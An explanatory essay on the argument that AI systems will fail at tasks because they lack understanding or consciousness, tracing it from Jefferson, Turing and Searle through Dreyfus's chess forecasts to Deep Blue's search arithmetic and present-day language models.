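# Underestimating AI Capability Because Systems Lack Understanding or Consciousness

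## How a claim about minds becomes a claim about limits

Since the early days of electronic computers, critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that machines will fail at certain tasks because they lack something people have, such as understanding, consciousness or a grasp of meaning. This report calls these things mentality. Capability, by contrast, is what a system can reliably do on a stated class of tasks under stated conditions, however it does it. Many philosophers argue about mentality without forecasting anything. The subject here is the argument that a machine will remain unable to do some task because it lacks mentality.

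A recent example comes from the debate about jobs. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper of *The Atlantic* published the essay *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*. Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'* quotes his claim that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". He called them "impressive probability gadgets" that write by guessing which word is likely to come next. Much of the essay is about other things, including people who use a chatbot as a therapist and companies that want to sell them artificial friends. Briefly's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent* quotes Harper's concession that the technology might transform the world.

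Harper has also kept promoting the essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, as Fortune (2026) recounts. There are decent grounds for doubting him. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, and researchers at SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, judge the effect on total employment to be small so far. Harper may turn out to be right about jobs, but the economists reached their view from labour data, without needing to decide whether a language model understands anything.

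### The argument in three steps

To get from Harper's sentence about understanding to a conclusion about jobs, a reader has to supply something that the sentence does not contain. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The system lacks M, where M is understanding, consciousness, meaning or some other kind of mentality.
2. Task T requires M.
3. So the system will not do T.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines, and expects the lack to last, has to accept the third. Public argument is mostly about the first line, that AI systems lack understanding or consciousness. Speakers usually leave the audience to fill in the second, that the capability in question requires it.

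Even if a critic shows that an AI system lacks understanding or consciousness, they can't conclude that it will fail at a task without also showing that the task requires what the system lacks. Hardly anyone thinks a pocket calculator understands numbers, but nobody infers that it will get long division wrong, because nobody believes long division requires understanding.

That is hard to show, because it covers every possible method of doing T, including ones nobody has invented. The usual evidence is that people do T by understanding it. This is reasonable evidence while understanding is the only known method, but it gets weaker as people find others. For jobs, the claim would have to be roughly that doing the tasks in entry-level office work to a standard an employer would pay for requires understanding. A reader can question that claim task by task. Refuting it would not prove Amodei right,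 because employment also depends on costs, laws and managers' decisions.

Harper's "do not, cannot, and will not" conflates three claims of very different strength. "Do not" describes the models of June 2025. "Cannot" covers a whole kind of system. "Will not" is a forecast, and it also assumes that developers will keep building that kind of system.

A person can agree that AI systems lack understanding or consciousness and still deny that this limits what they can do. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin takes this position in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). Lin holds that current models have no human-like understanding, no unified beliefs or intentions, and no phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be such a system. Harper would presumably agree. But Lin also credits the models with multistep reasoning and systematic generalization in bounded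 domains, and objects to treating their training method as proof that they merely manipulate symbols.

Lin also finds scientific publishers inferring limits from claims about minds. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science tell authors that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". An editor cannot tell from this whether a model could, for example, spot a missing control group in a manuscript. Lin would rather ask which tasks are at issue and how reliably a given system performs them under documented conditions. In the same policies, the publishers tell authors to disclose their use of AI and verify citations, which is sound advice whatever one thinks about machine creativity.

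Suppose the system then does T. Someone who held both premises can now give one up, by accepting either that T did not require M or that the system had M after all. The only other option is to change what M means, which is easy to do without noticing when M is "understanding".

### Two senses of "understanding"

Functional understanding is the ability to answer varied questions about a subject, explain it, and apply knowledge of it to new cases. A student understands falling bodies in this sense if they can work out how far a stone falls in three seconds, explain why a feather falls more slowly, and predict what would change on the Moon.

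Inner understanding means having something beyond performance, such as felt comprehension or real meaning, that a system could lack even if it behaved perfectly. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother says her 13-year-old daughter has no idea yet what love means. The daughter may use the word perfectly well, but she has not had the experience.

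On an intermediate view, understanding depends on what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how the parts of a subject fit together. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But only EQUATION can produce an answer for a time that is not in the table.

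Anyone who knows that LOOK-UP is a finite table can predict where it will fail, while the test score alone would have led to the wrong forecast. Sceptics who reason this way about real systems are using a legitimate method. It works because lacking a rule that covers new cases affects performance. Learning that LOOK-UP has no experience of falling would not have helped predict its failures, since EQUATION presumably has none either.

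People go wrong when they show that a system lacks understanding in one sense and then predict a limit that depends on the other. Suppose someone argues that a chatbot cannot understand anxiety because it has never felt anxious. If understanding anxiety means knowing from the inside what it is like, and the chatbot feels nothing, the conclusion follows. The speaker then adds that something with no understanding of anxiety will miss the signs of it in a patient's messages. That prediction is about functional understanding, and the argument doesn't support it. Testing it would require giving the chatbot messages from patients with and without anxiety and counting its errors. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists disputing whether a chatbot can understand anxiety, one with evidence about the system's internal representations, one about its performance, one about its history and one about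 its experience. Unless they state which account of understanding they hold, they will talk past one another.

The speaker could repair the argument by claiming that experience is the only way to acquire the competence. Chen and colleagues mention one version of this claim, the possibility that nobody can build an internal model of love without having experienced it. Evidence can count against such a claim, for example if a system that nobody credits with feelings acquires the competence anyway.

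An argument that uses "understanding" in one sense throughout still has a premise that needs support. If the word means functional understanding, it is easy to accept that the task requires it, since a task that involves answering new questions obviously requires the ability to answer them. But whether a system lacks that ability has to be established by testing, and the absence of an inner life does not establish it. If the word means inner understanding, a philosopher may be able to defend the claim that the system lacks it without running any tests. The claim that the task requires inner understanding then needs its own support, which speakers tend to leave out.

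The opposite error is to infer a mind from fluent output. Harper quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who describe this as imagining a mind behind the text. Neither error justifies the other. A user who wrongly takes a chatbot for a caring friend may still get working code from it, but that code doesn't prove the chatbot has an inner life.

### How a language-model system is built

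"The system" also needs a definition. Harper's phrase about guessing the next word accurately describes how a language model produces text, but it leaves out how developers shape the guesses and what software they put around the model. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from such a description alone that a system must lack an ability.

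A language model works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each of these into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode possible meanings. It then adjusts the vectors based on one another, using a network design called the transformer. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Finally, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

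In next-token training, developers run this process over an enormous body of text and compare the probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty at each point is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. An automatic procedure then changes the model's weights, its billions of adjustable numbers, to lower the average penalty. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or the dates of presidents, but training can build them into the weights if they help with prediction.

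This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may continue a question instead of answering it, as the old model GPT-2 did when Piper tried it.

Post-training then changes the same weights. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, a procedure that rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can come from the preferences of human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check on whether the answer is correct or the code runs properly. With an automatic check, a correct solution can earn the reward even if no person would have written it that way.

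The model's weights stay fixed once it is in use. Software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers have trained many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This can help because each new token depends on the text so far, so later steps can use intermediate results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning text answered "sugar cube". One with reasoning text considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean.

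The surrounding software can also treat part of the model's output as a command. When the model produces a search query or code in an agreed format, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a system that repeats this loop to pursue a user's goal. Tools alone can change performance a great deal. Lin cites GeneGPT, in which a language model still predicts tokens but can look things up in the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a benchmark of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

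Chen and colleagues separate claims about an architecture from claims about a trained model, a model with tools, and a model together with its human users. The last of these is the most relevant to jobs. In a 2024 randomized trial that Lin describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a follow-up trial, the physician and the model assessed each case independently before the model wrote a synthesis of their views. The physicians' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Both trials used the same model, so its understanding, or lack of it, cannot explain why physicians gained so much more from it in the second.

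## Arguments from consciousness: Jefferson, Turing and Searle

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave an early and much-quoted version of the argument in *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. Before agreeing that "machine equals brain", he required a machine to produce a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", not by putting symbols together at random, and to know that it had done so. He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. It could at most "artificially signal" such feelings, which he thought was easy to arrange.

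Jefferson's condition is about why the machine writes the sonnet. A machine that wrote excellent sonnets but felt nothing would fail it, so the condition does not imply that machines will write bad sonnets or none. But when *The Times* asked the University of Manchester for a reply, Alan Turing, a mathematician working there on one of the first electronic computers, answered a question about capability. He saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field the human intellect normally covers and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not exclude sonnets, though he thought another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better than a person would. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, traces much of Turing's famous 1950 paper to this 1949 exchange and to two seminars in Manchester later that year.

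Jefferson did make one prediction about behaviour. The physiologist Grey Walter had proposed a mechanical tortoise that would move towards some stimuli and away from others. Jefferson granted that it might look lifelike, but expected another tortoise to find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He thought sex hormones produce peculiarities of behaviour that nervous mechanisms alone do not explain, which is a testable claim about biological causes. Gonçalves argues that Turing answered this claim by including the imitation of men and women in his own test, since a machine that learned to pass as either would have done so without hormones.

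### Turing's reply

Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. He then considered nine objections. He called the fourth, which he took from Jefferson, the argument from consciousness.

Turing first answered that, on the most extreme version of this argument, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same reasoning, each of us would have to doubt that anyone else thinks. Most of us instead keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". This answer is too quick, since Jefferson could have accepted that other people are conscious because they have brains like his own, and still doubted that a machine built from valves was conscious.

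Turing's second answer to Jefferson is better. Oral examinations test whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and Turing imagined giving one to a machine that writes sonnets. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss the machine as an "easy contrivance" if it could keep up answers this good at length.

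An examination of this kind tests functional understanding. Jefferson could not have learned from it whether the machine felt anything, and Turing did not claim that he could. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but didn't think anyone had to solve that mystery before answering his question about the imitation game.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Programs in 2000 could not do this, and the language models that now hold such conversations store far more than 10⁹ binary digits. So Turing was too optimistic about the date, and probably about the storage. But because he specified a task, a date and a pass mark, people can check his forecast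 whatever they believe about machine consciousness.

### "You will never be able to make one do X"

Other critics granted that machines could do many things, but named something that they said no machine would ever do. Turing collected examples under the heading "various disabilities". His list mixes capabilities with mental states. Falling in love is a mental state, but making someone fall in love with the machine, which appears two entries later, is an effect on another person that a machine could have while feeling nothing. Some chatbot users have since said that they fell in love with a chatbot.

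Other items on the list have fared differently:

- **Making mistakes.** People expected a machine to give itself away by its perfect arithmetic. Turing replied that a machine playing the game could put in errors on purpose. He also separated mechanical faults from "errors of conclusion", where a machine works exactly as designed and produces a false statement. Language models make errors of conclusion so often that critics now cite their mistakes as evidence that they don't understand.
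- **Learning from experience.** Machines now do this, partly by a method that Turing sketched. He suggested starting with something like a child's mind and teaching it, using signals that make rewarded behaviour more likely to recur. These definitions, he noted, do not presuppose any feelings in the machine. Reinforcement learning works on the same principle. Turing also saw that rewards carry little information, so that the teacher needs another channel. For language models, next-token training supplies it. One gap remains: because the weights stay fixed in use, a model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software stores it.
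- **Being the subject of its own thought.** Turing left aside whether a machine has thoughts and said that its own workings could be the subject matter of its operations, for example if it helped to write its own programs. Engineers now use language models to write and debug the software that trains language models. Whether a model has thoughts is still in dispute.
- **Having as much diversity of behaviour as a person.** Turing put this down to storage, since until recently even a thousand digits had been rare. One model can now write code, discuss a poem and suggest a diagnosis. Without a robot, it still cannot do most of what people do with their hands.
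- **Enjoying strawberries and cream.** No test of performance bears on this. An early article in the journal *Philosophy*, *Can Machines Think?*, explains why: if a machine declared that it enjoyed strawberries and cream, we would not take the words as we take a person's, and might suppose it had a gramophone record inside. Any chatbot can now produce the sentence, and that settles nothing.

Turing gave two explanations for why people believed machines had these disabilities. One was induction from a poor sample. A person who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each useful for one narrow purpose, concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. People who reason this way about machines are making a forecast, and better machines can change their minds.

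Turing's other explanation was that the claims are often "disguised forms of the argument from consciousness". As evidence, he observed that explaining how a machine could do one of the things on the list makes little impression, because the method has to be mechanical and so seems "rather base". Someone who responds like this doubts that doing X mechanically would count, rather than that a machine could do X, so no performance could prove them wrong.

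Lady Lovelace's objection has a different premise, taken from Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to do. The physicist Douglas Hartree revived the remark in 1949, but allowed that someone might one day build a machine that learned. Turing agreed that this was possible. He also argued that although a machine follows its program, the programmer may not know what it will produce, because working out the consequences of a set of rules takes effort. Machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had calculated carelessly. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. He expected that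 even the teacher of a learning machine would be largely ignorant of its inner workings.

Turing did not expect this to silence the critic, who would say that the surprise came from a creative act in the observer and reflected no credit on the machine. As Turing saw, that reply returns the argument to consciousness. The dispute is now about who deserves the credit rather than what the machine produces.

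The mathematician Max Newman had suggested a way to keep the debate on the first question. At the Manchester seminar of October 1949, according to the minutes that Gonçalves quotes, he treated the belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new as something "to be worked on experimentally". He asked whether a machine could produce the logician Kurt Gödel's original paper on the limits of formal systems. Jefferson, in the minutes of *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, admitted that the respiratory system is mechanical "but not 'Mind'". Only Newman's remark suggests an experiment. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, which refutes "never do anything really new" on its ordinary reading. It is harder to say whether they have done anything as original as Gödel's paper.

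### The Chinese Room

The most influential argument that computers lack understanding assumes that they perform perfectly. John Searle (1980) made it in *Minds, brains, and programs*, in response to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story does not mention it. Schank's programs could also give such answers, because they had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

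Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Then comes a third batch, with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside regard the first batch as background information, the second as a story, the third as questions and his output as answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". His argument then runs:

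1. The man in the room runs the program and answers as well as a native speaker.
2. He understands no Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The Chinese Room argument doesn't imply a limit on performance, because it starts by assuming that the man in the room can give good answers by following a rulebook. A critic who uses it to argue that computers lack understanding, and will therefore give poor answers about stories, contradicts that assumption. The critic could instead deny that any rulebook could be good enough, but that is a separate claim and needs evidence that the thought experiment doesn't provide.

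Searle and the critics whose replies he discussed also took for granted that the system's behaviour is as good as a person's. Some critics said that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, and still not understand a word. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle imagined himself inside the robot, where some symbols come from the camera and others move the arms, and he still doesn't know what they mean. When critics proposed simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, he replaced the cells with water pipes and valves. Philosophers still disagree about whether his answers work.

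Searle accepted that some machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine. He allowed that something made of different materials might also understand, if it had the brain's power to cause mental states. He argued against what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and that its program explains human thought. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. As Searle used them, neither term describes how well a system performs, although people sometimes use "weak AI" to mean AI of limited ability.

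Searle mostly kept to this. After IBM's program Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, he wrote an article in *The Wall Street Journal*, which Brad Warthen quotes in *Just FYI*. The article's headline, that Watson didn't know it had won, presupposes that Watson did win.

Searle went further in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines much more capable than people. He wrote that superintelligent computers rising up and killing us on their own is "not a real danger". *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as saying that such machines have literally no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency. Searle accepted that behaviour is enough for flying aeroplanes, driving cars and winning at chess. But he argued that malicious motivation has to be real, and that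 it cannot be real without consciousness.

This is a forecast with the three steps set out earlier: the machine lacks consciousness, setting out to destroy us requires consciousness, so the machine won't do it. If "setting out" means forming a conscious intention, the second step is true by definition, but then the conclusion rules out only conscious malice. People could still die because a machine chose actions that killed them. As Searle's own example implies, a chess program picks moves that defeat its opponent without wanting to win. A system that selected harmful actions in the same way would be no less dangerous because it lacked feelings. A post on Oxford University Press's blog argues that Searle's reassurance fails even if the Chinese Room succeeds. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, credits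 his review with drawing out real ambiguities about minds but finds that it scarcely addresses Bostrom's ideas. None of this shows that Bostrom was right. A sceptic could still have relevant reasons to disagree with him, such as doubting that anyone will build such a system or thinking that people would keep control of it.

### Behaviour and mind as separate questions

A philosophical zombie, another thought experiment with the same structure, is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but with no consciousness. It writes sonnets, passes oral examinations and complains of toothache. If zombies are possible, human-level performance does not logically require consciousness. Even if they are impossible, it follows only that every exact physical copy of a person is conscious, which leaves open what a machine built quite differently could do without consciousness. The thought experiment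 cannot settle whether consciousness does something in human thinking that nothing else could do, because that depends on how brains and machines work.

Early on, some writers separated the question of what a machine can do from the question of whether it has a mind. MacKay concluded in the 1950s, in *From Mechanism to Mind*, that an artificial system could in principle meet any test for mentality based on its activity, but that this would not guarantee it had a mind. He saw this as no threat to the Christian doctrine of man.

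In the best-known remark on the subject, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) called Turing's question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine crosses the ocean whether or not we call it swimming. But Dijkstra was not an AI enthusiast. In the same talk, *The threats to computing science*, he mocked the "dogma" that machines can do whatever we do, better and more cheaply, and complained about word processors and a telephone company's computer. Quoting his remark to suggest that machines will match people adds a forecast he didn't make.

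In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separated the question of what AI could do from whether it would be conscious. He considered whether AI as intelligent as people would lead to AI far more intelligent than people, reasoning that a machine better than us at designing machines could design one better than itself. He argued that brain emulation would produce human-level AI, because the brain is a machine and we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Searle would object that the simulation might have no mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence "wholly in terms of behavior and behavioral dispositions". He argued that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

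Chalmers made this stipulation even though he considers consciousness important. He believes that a system with the same internal computational structure as a person would also have a mind, and defends that view later in the paper. The stipulation does not prove his conclusion, since a reader can still doubt that anyone will manage to emulate a brain, or that smarter machines will keep producing smarter ones. Nor does it answer J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argue on mathematical grounds that a computer cannot even match what people do. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

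### Whether a machine can be an artist

The philosopher Sean Kelly's essay *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) makes a modern version of Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written from felt emotion. Kelly's example is the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who abandoned conventional tonality and changed what people understood music to be. Kelly grants that we could easily build a machine that invents a way of making music as different from ours as Schoenberg's was from his predecessors'. But he denies that its output would be creative in the way Schoenberg's was, because we could not properly interpret it as expressing a vision of how the world should be. He compares the machine to a monkey at a typewriter that happens to produce *Othello*, which we wouldn't count as a great playwright.

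Kelly differs from Jefferson in saying that an artist's response to the needs of the time does not have to be conscious. He still requires an author whose work we can rightly understand as such a response, and he thinks only a human being qualifies. His claim is about what counts as creation, so a reader can accept it and still expect machines to write music that fills concert halls.

But Kelly also writes that a machine cannot change our standards for judging music. This claim about listeners doesn't follow from the claim about authors. Listeners might come to love machine-made music and judge later music by it, whether or not they were right to call the machine an artist. Kelly concedes that we may one day attribute creativity to machines, but says that if we do, we will have denigrated ourselves. He is then saying how listeners ought to respond, so a change in musical taste would not count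 against him.

Kelly argues that a machine cannot massively surpass us in mathematical creativity. Suppose a machine resolves an important open problem. If experts can follow the proof, Kelly allows that the machine might be considered a creative mathematician, but says it will not have massively surpassed us. If they can't follow it, he says, it isn't a proof, because a proof has to convince someone.

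In the first half, Kelly overlooks that following a proof is much easier than finding one. A machine that produced a thousand proofs, each of which experts could understand after a month's work but would not have found in a lifetime, would far surpass them at finding proofs. In the second half, he leaves out proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Experts can understand why such a program is reliable even if they can't follow the proof it checks. Kelly could reply that a proof nobody follows doesn't help us understand why the theorem is true, and that such understanding is the purpose of mathematics. Many mathematicians would agree, but this is a view about what mathematicians should value, and it doesn't limit which theorems a machine can prove.

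## "Brute force" in chess: what was predicted and what Deep Blue did

Nobody disputes what counts as winning at chess, so the game was a clearer test than sonnets or concertos of what a machine could do without human-like thought. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made the best-known early forecast, an optimistic one. He predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. It took forty years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. In the meantime, several critics argued that strong chess needs insight or general intelligence. They did not think programs could compensate with brute-force search, which means choosing a move by examining very many continuations with little selection among them.

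### Dreyfus, Papert and Mac Hack

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, started from a chess player's spoken commentary that Simon had published. The player first notices that an opposing rook is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and then works through the moves that might exploit this, which he called "counting out". He thought players zero in using "fringe consciousness", a marginal awareness of the whole board that makes one part of it look promising or dangerous. He argued that computers can only count out, and that the number of continuations grows exponentially. He therefore expected programs to succeed at games simple enough to count out, such as checkers, and to fail at games where players need a sense of the whole board to limit the continuations they consider.

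Dreyfus also argued that rules of thumb could not replace this awareness. Whether a piece is in danger, for example, depends on what defends it, whether capturing it exposes a king to check and who is ahead, among other things, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A programmer can either cut the definition short, which leads to crude play, or try to complete it, which sends the program into a loop. Human players avoid the problem because they make their idea of danger only as precise as the decision requires. Dreyfus concluded that past a certain point, the limits of such programs become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

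His most quoted sentence on the subject, that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", describes the programs of 1965, and his report that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a program in 1960 wasn't a prediction that children always would. But he did predict that significant developments in chess and similar areas would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", and he wrote that the boundary of what digital computers could do was near.

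In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and lost. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) reports that he later called himself a rank amateur. But *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes Mac Hack as the first program to play as well as an average tournament player. The newsletter SIGART printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that the sentence was a statement of fact, not a prediction.

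Seymour Papert, the MIT computer scientist who had arranged the game, asked in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known that a strong program was about to appear. He then asked whether Mac Hack was a "significant development". If Dreyfus said yes, his way of locating the boundary had already failed once. If he said no, because Mac Hack merely played creditable tournament chess, then a "near" boundary could lie beyond what most people can do, and Dreyfus had no grounds for calling researchers deluded.

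Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus treated chess and checkers as different in kind when they differed in degree, with perhaps 30 legal moves in an average chess position and 7 in checkers. Even if existing computers were too weak for chess, one could still ask what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". He also warned against relying on introspection, since we can't infer from our impression of how we play chess how a machine must play to get the same result.

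Dreyfus was right about a good deal. Simon's ten years passed without a computer becoming chess champion. *AI prediction case study 2* credits Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, with recognising a pattern in which early successes led to lofty claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He was also right that people don't choose which moves to think about by rapid counting. That is a claim about people, so nothing a machine does could refute it.

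Dreyfus's wider target was symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence from explicit facts and rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he conceded that nobody had proved this impossible, but judged that it had reached a dead end because much of common sense is know-how that people cannot write down as facts. That judgment has held up well. Developers of today's language models train neural networks on examples instead of writing rules, and Dreyfus had welcomed the return of neural networks in 1992. But those networks run on ordinary digital computers, and in 1965 he had classed the use of natural language among activities that were totally intractable for such machines.

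### Forecasts of the 1970s

*Man and machine* (1977), a chapter by the psychologist and chess master Eliot Hearst, opens with two quotations, Simon's forecast and a 1975 remark by another psychologist, Earl Hunt, that "Today's chess programs are trivial opponents for master players". Hunt was describing the programs of his day, and his remark would have been a poor guide to the next ten years. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) reported that CHESS 4.6, a program from Northwestern University, had beaten all-human fields in two American tournaments in 1976. In 1983 the machine Belle passed 2200, the rating that marks a national master.

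The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a much bolder forecast in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that a program that could beat anyone at chess would not be just a chess program. Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes him as saying that such programs would be "programs of general intelligence". Invited to play, one of them might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and look at it as a whole, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess. He called this speculation and said his opinions might change. A champion program that did nothing except play chess would refute the forecast.

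Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was just as confident. In January 1988 a reporter asked him whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought, a machine Hsu and colleagues had built as graduate students, beat Grandmaster Bent Larsen.

### How a program chooses a move

A chess program generates its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. Players call each move by one side a half-move. The resulting tree soon becomes too large to follow to the end of the game, since Hsu and colleagues put the number of possible games at 10¹²⁰. So the program stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function. A simple one might add up the program's pieces, with 1 point for a pawn and 3 for a knight, and subtract the opponent's. Better ones include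 features such as pawn structure and the safety of the king:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures one feature of the position, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts.

The program then works backwards from these scores by a rule called minimax. It takes the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the program. Suppose it looks two half-moves ahead and has only two moves, A and B. The opponent can answer A by reaching positions that score +1 or +2, and B by reaching positions that score −1 or +9. A is therefore worth +1 and B is worth −1, so the program plays A, even though B would lead to +9 if the opponent blundered.

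Alpha-beta pruning could have saved the program some work here. Once the program knows that A guarantees +1 and has found the reply to B that scores −1, it can stop examining B, because B is already worse than A and finding more replies cannot make it better. The chosen move always scores as high as the one full minimax would choose, so the program doesn't need to judge which moves look promising. Pruning saves more work when the program examines the best moves first, so programmers use simple ordering rules, such as trying captures early.

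Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played Kasparov, could examine about 200 million positions a second. In three minutes that makes

200,000,000 × 180 = 3.6 × 10¹⁰ positions.

With about 35 legal moves in each position, searching d half-moves ahead without pruning means examining about 35ᵈ positions. Since 35⁷ is about 6.4 × 10¹⁰, Deep Blue could have searched almost 7 half-moves this way in three minutes, but 12 half-moves would have taken it more than 500 years. If the program always examined the best move first, alpha-beta pruning would cut the number of positions to roughly its square root, 35^(d/2), doubling the depth it could reach in three minutes to nearly 14 half-moves.

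Dreyfus had objected that every known way of limiting the search either excluded some possibly good moves or left the risk of exponential growth. Alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that cannot change the result at the chosen depth. The growth is still exponential, but each further half-move multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35. That is slightly less than the factor of 7 that Papert used for checkers without pruning, and Dreyfus had accepted that machines could count out the moves in checkers well enough to play a good game.

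According to Hsu and colleagues, programmers found in the 1970s that each extra half-move of search depth added about 200 points to a program's rating. Each extra half-move took six times as much work, so programs would keep getting better at chess as long as computers kept getting faster at an exponential rate.

A program can also use search to do without a complete definition of danger, by playing out the captures and scoring what is left on the board. Most programs do this in a "quiescence search", which continues past the normal depth until the exchanges are over.

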